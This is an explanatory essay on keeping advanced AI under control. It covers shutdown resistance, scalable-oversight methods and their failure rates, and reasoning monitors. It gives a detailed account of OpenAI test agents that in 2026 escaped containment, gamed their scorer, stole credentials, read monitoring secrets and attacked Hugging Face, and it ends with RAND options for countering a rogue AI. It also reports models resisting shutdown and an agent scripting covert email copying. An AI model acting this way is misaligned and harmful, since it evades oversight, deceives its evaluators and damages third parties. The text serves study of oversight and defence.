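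Thornley prefers to make the machine unable to rank some of its options against each other. It would still prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if the long one yielded more facts. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave almost exactly this way in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and choose at random between shorter and longer runs.

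He complains that this makes them less useful. If a machine could finish 5 tasks in a short run or 100 in a long one and chose between them at random, it would average 52.5, while an ordinary machine would finish 100. People might accept that loss if they were convinced the danger was real, but competitors who were not convinced would have an advantage.

### Tests on current models

In tests in 2025 and 2026, some AI models sometimes kept working on a task instead of allowing a shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran one of these tests, think that such resistance may be hard to eliminate in some leading models. Thorstad replies that the most thorough study covered one harmless task and that most of the resistance that remained after explicit instructions came from a single model. He also cites DeepMind researchers who found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in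 three leading models. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes turning any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, which would at least provide a wider range of tasks.

The dispute matters to developers because a model that misunderstood its instructions is easier to fix than one that had decided to resist. But Thorstad's explanation, that the models were finishing the work they had been given, is compatible with Russell's argument, in which the coffee robot has a reason to resist shutdown simply because it can't finish its task if it is switched off. None of these models was a superintelligence, and even if one of them had accepted shutdown, that would not prove that a much more capable model would.

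### What has to be off

People also have to decide what a shutdown should include. Tyler pointed out that a machine may build other machines and subcontract work to outsiders. If it switched itself off, people could still face "an army of its minions and hired help" continuing the original task. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes the machine's decision to obey a shutdown instruction from the shutdown itself, since a machine could obey without the whole system stopping.

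Delegation makes a system hard to switch off even when every part tries to cooperate. If a stop order has to pass through five layers of software agents to reach the 1,000 doing the work, and each handover succeeds 99 per cent of the time, an average of about 49 of the 1,000 would never receive it. Modified copies also make it hard to define what must be switched off, as they do for what must stay in the box when the system is an oracle.

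"Off" is also hard to define for a machine in the middle of a physical task. Soares and colleagues asked what a machine should do if it were told to shut down while putting up a building. Stopping all the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling the unfinished work safely could keep part of the machine running for days. Tyler worried that a machine told to take no action after a certain date might destroy itself to make sure it complied. It might also leave helpers behind if its goals extended past that date, or leave its pollution for afterwards if they didn't.

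Tyler suggested that the machine first enter a quiet state, in which it gains only by not doing its earlier work and so has a reason to call off its helpers. It would also switch off any machines it had built, treating them as parts of itself, and keep track of outside contractors and tell them to stop. He thought the problem reasonably tractable if people regularly switched the machine off and inspected it, but he expected them to be reluctant because it would be so useful. His suggestions seem sensible for a cooperative machine. With an uncooperative one, people would have to rely on the machine's own list of its copies and helpers, and they could not easily check that the list was complete.

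### Before an escape

A machine's cooperation in being shut down would be even more valuable after an escape, because people would otherwise have to find every copy themselves. But they could no longer make an unwilling machine cooperate, since it would probably resist a change to its goals. Every design described here therefore has to be working before the machine escapes.

Even then, some designs would help more than others. A machine with utility indifference would not resist a stop order, but it would not try to stay reachable either, so copies on unfamiliar computers might never receive one. A machine like the robot in the off-switch game might return for instructions, but only while it believed that people knew something it did not. A shutdown-seeking machine would stop itself once it controlled its own switch, but its designers would need to have defined shutdown to include its copies.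 A fully corrigible machine would restore contact with its operators and help them stop every copy, but nobody has demonstrated one with abilities close to those of a superintelligence.

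## Human oversight of work that humans cannot fully judge

The safety of a machine that obeys every stop order still depends on people knowing when to give one. An overseer who can't tell good work from bad can't steer the worker or notice that she is losing control. In the off-switch game, the robot had a reason not to ask the human because the human might judge wrongly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats oversight as both understanding and controlling a process, and uses the term *oversight gap* for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets.

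When people cannot fully judge a model's work, the harm starts during training. In a common method, people rate a model's behaviour, and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. If the raters keep approving a certain kind of bad answer, the model learns to give it more often. Paul Christiano, who helped invent this method, warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead.

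If a machine writes a million lines of complicated code, a reviewer who reads 1,000 lines every working day needs about four years to read it all, and may still not know whether it is safe to run. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods for weaker judges to supervise work they could not fully check unaided. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI published two such methods, debate and iterated amplification, which both use AI systems to help the human judge.

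### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue against each other:

1. Two systems receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors.

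A system trained through debate can later give its answer without debating. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show where this holds.

One of their examples shows how a debate can shrink a large question to a small one. The question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six, but one system, Alice, claims seven. The judge can add and can check whether one number is prime, but has no time to check all 16. Whenever the other system, Bob, challenges a count, Alice has to split it into counts for the two halves of that range.

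| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

Alice's two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of the counts must be false too. She ends up claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge divides it by 3 and rules against her. If she had answered six, she could have given the true count every time. Because each split halves the range, a dispute about all the primes up to a trillion would narrow to one number after about 40 splits.

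A more general argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge who can do only calculations whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the question can, working alone, solve only the problems in a class called P. If one system supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The judge needn't examine every line of argument, because a strong opponent picks out the one most likely to expose a lie.

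Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, since real debaters are imperfect and real judges make mistakes. Their only experiment used a simple program as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing agents chose the pixels. They also noted that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if the judge never sees the coin. Similarly, two systems could not settle by debate what a machine had done on a computer whose records were lost.

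Bob also has to know where the lie is. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the original theory assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. The paper presents versions in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. A remaining difficulty is the *obfuscated argument*, which has so many plausible steps that an honest opponent may know the conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) reviews progress on this problem and presents new debate rules with worst-case mathematical guarantees.

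### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, gave the human a team of assistants instead of two opponents. The assistants are copies of the AI that is being trained:

1. A person takes a hard question and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the AI answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
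4. The AI learns to predict the team's answer without help.
5. The improved AI provides the assistants for the next round.

At first the AI answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can answer alone. Once it answers simple questions reliably, the person and the AI together can handle slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. Someone who wants to know the main risks in a hundred-page design can ask about each part and let the assistants look at the details. If each question is split into five smaller ones, ten levels of splitting would produce nearly ten million questions at the lowest level, but she would never have to read more than five answers at a time.

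Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The AI learned them almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of answers. But a hand-written program took the place of the human, so, as they acknowledged, the tests did not show whether people can break up realistic questions.

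Some questions may not divide cleanly into parts that can be judged separately. Each clause of a contract can look harmless to the assistant that reads it, while two clauses together give away the company. Small error rates also add up. If one in a million of the smallest answers is wrong, ten million of them will contain about ten errors, and the person at the top may not be able to tell whether any of them matters.

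### Training a strong model with a weak one

Debate and amplification try to improve the judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens if the judge stays weak. They worked at OpenAI and used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers. They measured success as

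share of the gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 75, and the same strong model scores 90 when trained on correct answers, the student has recovered half the gap between 60 and 90. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 60 and recover none of the gap.

On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a supervisor only about as capable as GPT-2. It typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and the performance GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct labels. An extra training term that encouraged confident answers raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Burns and colleagues suggested that a strong model has already learned much of what it needs, so the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. The results were much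 worse when the models had to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, a task closer to the judgment that developers rely on to shape a model's behaviour.

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which a superhuman model might be harder to train. It would probably be good at predicting human judgments, so it could more easily learn to reproduce people's mistakes. It would also have no text showing superhuman performance to learn from, whereas GPT-4 had read a great deal of text showing how humans perform the tasks it was tested on. The experiment is also limited as evidence about control, because it tested whether the student could give correct answers when it had no apparent reason to hide them.

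### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseer falls behind. They had AI models play four games between a *Guard*, which oversees, and a *Houdini*, which tries to defeat the oversight. From the results they gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role, using the Elo system from chess:

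Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They estimated how much a model's rating in each role rises with its general ability. They used this to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability.

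| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guesses succeeds half the time, while a player acting at random in the other games almost never wins. Engels and colleagues expected all these success rates to fall further against stronger systems. They noted that American nuclear reactors, by contrast, must keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year.

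The effect of greater capability varied by game. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, so oversight could improve if the overseer kept pace with the model it oversaw. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, though mainly because more capable Houdinis more often produced a program that worked. The researchers instructed the models to act as opponents, and a model that resisted oversight for its own reasons might behave differently.

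The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps in *nested oversight*, in which people use a weak model they trust to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but more of them are needed, and every one has to succeed.

An invented example shows when nesting helps. Suppose the final system is 1,200 points more able than the first trusted model, and ratings in both roles rise point for point with general ability. Suppose also that the game favours the Guard, so that between two equally able models the Guard's rating is 800 points higher. Engels and colleagues' formula then gives:

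| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 95% | 80% |
| 7 | 97% | 83% |
| 20 | 99% | 76% |

Seven steps are best here. If the game did not favour the Guard at all, a single step would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, and adding steps would lower the chance of success further. Nesting therefore helps only when the overseer already has an advantage. Even with the 83 per cent chance of success, people who had to repeat the process four times would more likely than not fail at least once.

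The calculation also assumes that a model that passes its test is fit to test the next model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this a core research gap, because nobody has verified that the overseeing AI systems are aligned with people's goals.

### Debate with people and with training in 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, once before and once after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the subject.

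The accuracy of individual judgments rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was sometimes the wrong one, accuracy did not improve. Groups that read a debate and then pooled their judgments in a weighted vote did best, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. These gains are encouraging because the debates made people more accurate even though one side always defended a false answer. But random guessing would have been right half the time, and more than four in ten individual judgments were still wrong after the debate.

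Debate helped weaker AI models less consistently. In one comparison, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why the results vary. The study paired stronger AI critics with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems, and compared debate with a format in which a model defended its own solution unopposed. Debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the gain came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument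 added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

Debate is meant to be a training method, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests it as one. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge's approval was the only reward, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They then added a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6. Training with an answer key reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

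The improvement depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasive AI likewise lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. But a short limit can also exclude true objections that take more than 150 words to explain.

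Debate may be unsafe even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that rules can make debaters report evidence accurately and still leave them free to choose what else the judge reads and how to frame it. A gatekeeper could therefore get a true answer to a technical question and also come to sympathize with the machine that gave it after reading the same transcript.

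### Reading a model's reasoning

Overseers can also look at how a model reached its answer. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, which people or other models can read for signs of trouble. This could reveal a bad plan even when the overseer cannot judge the finished work, but only if the text reflects what the model is doing. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers and others described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile" in a 2025 paper.

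OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying a change in its design and taking it further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

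### From modest gaps to a superintelligence

The argument from complexity theory applies best to a superintelligence, because it sets no limit on the debaters' ability. But the dispute must end in something the judge can check, such as whether 15 is prime, which no superintelligence can change. A dispute over whether a plan would leave people in control in 50 years may not end that way. The argument also requires an opponent that is able and willing to expose a lie. Two superintelligent debaters might agree to deceive the judge, like the machines that preferred to divide the world between them.

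The experiments carry over less well to a superintelligence. As the gap in ability widens, one of Elasky and colleagues' two conditions becomes easier to meet and the other harder, since a superintelligent critic would certainly spot more errors than a human judge, but the judge would find it harder to check what the critic said. The ratings that Engels and colleagues used may also stop meaning much, because they come from people's votes, and people can't reliably vote for the better of two answers when they understand neither. Nobody knows how many rating points ahead of a human a superintelligence would be, or whether a single number could describe the difference.

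Debate and amplification also work only through training, which an escaped machine would no longer have to accept.

Researchers disagree about how much these methods could achieve. At a conference in August 2026, recorded in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning a superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions, and Geoffrey Irving, first author of the debate proposal, signalled strong disagreement. In Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says he believes no laboratory has yet sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring.

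Christiano, who worked on both of the 2018 methods, is also doubtful. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves. Good hoped for the same thing in 1965, but people would still need a way to tell the machine's good advice from bad.

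## The escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026

Debate and amplification assume that someone is judging the machine's work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone at OpenAI noticing. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorized attack. The agents were far from superintelligent, and people stopped them in less than two weeks. The case therefore tested containment and recovery under much easier conditions than a superintelligence would present.

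### What the agents were supposed to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to turn that weakness into a working attack. OpenAI kept the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. It also turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do.

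Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI said in its technical report of August 2026 that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

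The main events were as follows, with times in UTC:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving each other messages. Some reach the internet, and an internal team notices. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents. On-call staff advise that the test does not need to stop. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal service. OpenAI discovers that agents had gained administrator control of it, rebuilds it and resumes the tests. |
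| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | A security alert at 12:03 leads OpenAI to agents inside its own research systems. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
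| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that they are probably investigating the same agents. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack. |

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The fullest account of the agents' reasons is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

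In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, so they looked for a way to fool it and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

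The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the attack to help the group's research, and because they tended to help their peers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, occasionally under pressure from agents that METR calls recruiters.

The paperclip and postage-stamp machines in the earlier example colluded because each would get a larger share, but the agents in July cooperated even when an individual agent lost its own chance of success by doing so. They had similar tasks, and most ran on the same model. A machine guard built from the same model as the machine it watches might help it just as readily.

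Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* blames a training method in which a program checks only a model's final answer. A model that cheats to get the right answer then receives the same reward as one that does the work. OpenAI's review found that cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the main model, which fits this explanation. The agents pursued a high score instead of the ability the score was supposed to measure, much as Yudkowsky expected Hibbard's machine to pursue the signs of happiness.

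In a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified results, but the falsifications the investigators found were small tests of a way to mislead the scorer. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler cases.

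OpenAI chose the period that the investigators examined and had the right to remove confidential information from their report. METR took no payment, and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable, so the report's figures are estimates.

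### How people noticed and stopped the agents

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used an AI model to sort security alerts, and a combination of those alerts revealed the intrusion. They then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. They had first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands, so they switched to an openly available model on their own computers. Hugging Face also closed the weaknesses the attackers had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

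The attack may already have been fading by then. METR found that many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified, ended at about the same time early on 12 July, but it does not know why.

OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. It had also found the same account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation.

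OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled the message board, restricted network access and blocked ExploitGym from running. They also began rebuilding the systems the agents had entered. OpenAI had tried a less thorough repair on 6 July, when it rebuilt the internal service, but agents were back on the internet less than two days later.

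Finding every version of the model took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work on that family of models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and any models derived from it. Four days later, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. OpenAI had missed this version even though it was searching its own computers, had full authority over them, and there was no sign that the models were hiding. A search for copies of an escaped superintelligence on other people's computers would have none of these advantages.

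### Whether the agents took over much of OpenAI

Stuart Russell made a stronger claim in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times, he told a conference that the agents had broken into Hugging Face but then "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well".

OpenAI's technical report supports only part of this. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of computers in OpenAI's research environment and access to several services that manage its cloud systems. OpenAI did not say what share of its computing this represented, and it reported no effect on customer data or its products, so the published evidence does not show that the agents took over "a large part of OpenAI". The introduction to Christiano's 2026 lectures describes a narrower takeover, of "the cluster running their evaluation".

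The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July belonged to a separate test and used a different internal model, so it is also misleading to say that the same agents came back. They succeeded partly because they found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. In one way this is more worrying than Russell's version, because stopping one group of agents does not prevent a later group from using what the first group left.

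### Other incidents in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious of many incidents. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped its control several other times. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had also reported agents that broke out of test environments to cheat on their tasks, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These reports make it unlikely that the behaviour came from a fault specific to OpenAI. They do not show which company has the worst problem, because a company that looks harder or reports more openly will record more incidents.

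In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to The Indian Express, the company also warned that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer".

OpenAI reported a different kind of incident on 18 November. An agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as saying that the cause might be training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. The agent did not escape or do any harm, but the incident shows that an agent can prepare to deceive people even outside a test.

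### Lost control or poor security

One interpretation of the July events is that OpenAI lost control of its agents and then regained it. For the eleven and a half days between the agents' return to the internet and the alert of 19 July, OpenAI could not reliably direct, constrain or stop them because it did not know what they were doing. It had a working off switch but did not know that it needed to use it, which was the problem Wiener had described in 1960.

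Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the case "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to NPR. In a personal post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. Nobody can check the percentage, because nobody knows what the remaining steps to a takeover would be. According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, the agents still lacked two important features of a takeover attempt: treating humans as obstacles to overcome and aiming to take over completely.

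The other interpretation is that this was a security failure. OpenAI ran a very persistent model without its usual safeguards, gave it tasks that were probably impossible and let many agents share an internal service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. The containment failed because of software faults and alerts that nobody followed up properly, not because of any theoretical limit on what people can prove about programs.

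Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, compares the case with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet after a student released it in 1988. He asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under American computer crime law. On this view, the people who ran the experiment are responsible for what it did, whatever the agents' motives. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

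OpenAI has some evidence that its normal safeguards would have helped. In later experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products made agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems during the test. OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company examined. OpenAI believes the monitoring it now applies to models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

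These are OpenAI's own findings, and METR did not examine whether the safeguards work. A hundredfold reduction would also leave some risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. It would have reduced the 700 attackers to seven. Seven agents might never have organised an attack on this scale, but a single agent found the working credentials and later the first way to get private data out of Hugging Face. Companies also need to test models without safeguards to learn what the models can do, so some of the most capable models will keep running under the weakest restrictions.

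The security interpretation better explains how the escape happened and how to prevent a similar one. But it does not show that OpenAI was in control, because poor security was the reason OpenAI lost control.

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control. Whether the July events contradict this depends on how "loss of control" is defined. OpenAI did lose control of its agents by the UN panel's definition, so on that definition the assessment was out of date within five months. If the term means a loss that people have no clear way to reverse, the assessment still holds, because OpenAI and Hugging Face recovered. But the agents had found previously unknown software faults and coordinated hundreds of other agents, and an irreversible escape would probably require both abilities.

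### Why recovery was possible

The most important condition was that the agents depended on OpenAI's computers. They acted on other companies' machines and left programs there that took instructions from them, but OpenAI's report does not describe a copy of either model running outside the company. When OpenAI ended the tests, it stopped the agents everywhere. A superintelligence that had copied itself to other computers would keep running after its makers shut down the original.

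The agents also made little effort to hide from people. They aimed their deception almost entirely at an automatic scorer. They wrote about their plans in plain language in their reasoning and left thousands of messages on a shared board, which made the investigation much easier once people started looking. A superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human control would have a strong reason to hide its plans and would be better at hiding them than these agents were.

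Hugging Face's defenders had AI agents that were roughly capable enough for the task. The agents could trace what the attackers had done and keep up with their speed, as supporters of AI guards had hoped. Defenders against the first superintelligence would have no comparable tools unless they had another superintelligence they could trust.

The defenders also did not need to be fast. OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice that its agents were on the internet, yet the damage was still limited and repairable. A machine that thought a million times faster than humans, like Vinge's prisoner, would have about 31,000 years of thinking time in the same period.

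Finally, the model was a research prototype, so OpenAI could shut it down without interrupting any service that customers relied on. The same could be true of a superintelligence, but not if people had come to depend on it.

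## Emergency plans for regaining control after an escape

OpenAI was able to end the July 2026 attack by stopping its own tests because the agents still ran on its computers. Emergency planners have to work out what people could do about a system that no longer needs its developer's computers. Nearly all the work on this question dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from RAND, a non-profit American research organisation.

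### Three measures with worldwide reach

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three extreme measures. Vermeer assumed an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He chose measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He therefore left out cutting power to particular data centres, which is too local, and trying to deter or persuade the AI.

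The most violent measure is a *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse*. The United States would detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground, and each explosion would send out a fast pulse that induces high voltages in wires and antennas. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. The pulse would strike every exposed device in the area, so nobody would have to find the AI's copies first.

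The electromagnetic pulse from one nuclear explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions, and how long is unknown. Bigger bombs would hardly help, because the pulse's peak strength levels off as bomb size increases.

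Buildings also weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts its strength to a tenth, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The attack might therefore wreck the power grid but leave the machine's best computers working. Losing electricity could still hamper the machine, but people would lose it too, along with much of the equipment they needed to fight back. The attack would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concluded that the pulse may not be a viable option, and that responders who knew where the machine was running would do better to cut the power there.

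Shutting down the internet would leave the computers intact but could stop the machine from spreading further or coordinating its copies. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

| Target | What the United States would need | How the machine might still communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, the system that determines how data travels between networks | Control of nearly all the largest network operators at once, most of them probably abroad | Through smaller or private networks |
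| The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run the 13 root servers, nine of them based in the United States | By using the numerical addresses directly |
| Physical connections | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Through satellites, private cables and links within countries |

Shutting down the domain name system, which looks like the easiest target, might barely affect a capable machine because the system exists mainly for human convenience. Most people's lookups would probably fail after about a day. Physically shutting down the whole internet is infeasible because there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. However, Vermeer thought that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and certain groups of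 cables would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic.

Banks, traffic control, emergency services and armed forces depend on the internet, so shutting it down for a long time would do enormous damage. It would also leave every existing copy of the superintelligence in place, and people would have to organise the search for them without the internet.

The remaining measure is defensive AI, a modern version of the guardian machines that Drexler and Moravec imagined. Vermeer described two kinds. *Digital vermin*, an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto the computers the rogue AI was using and waste the processing time it needed. A *hunter/killer AI* would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Either would probably do less damage than a pulse or a shutdown.

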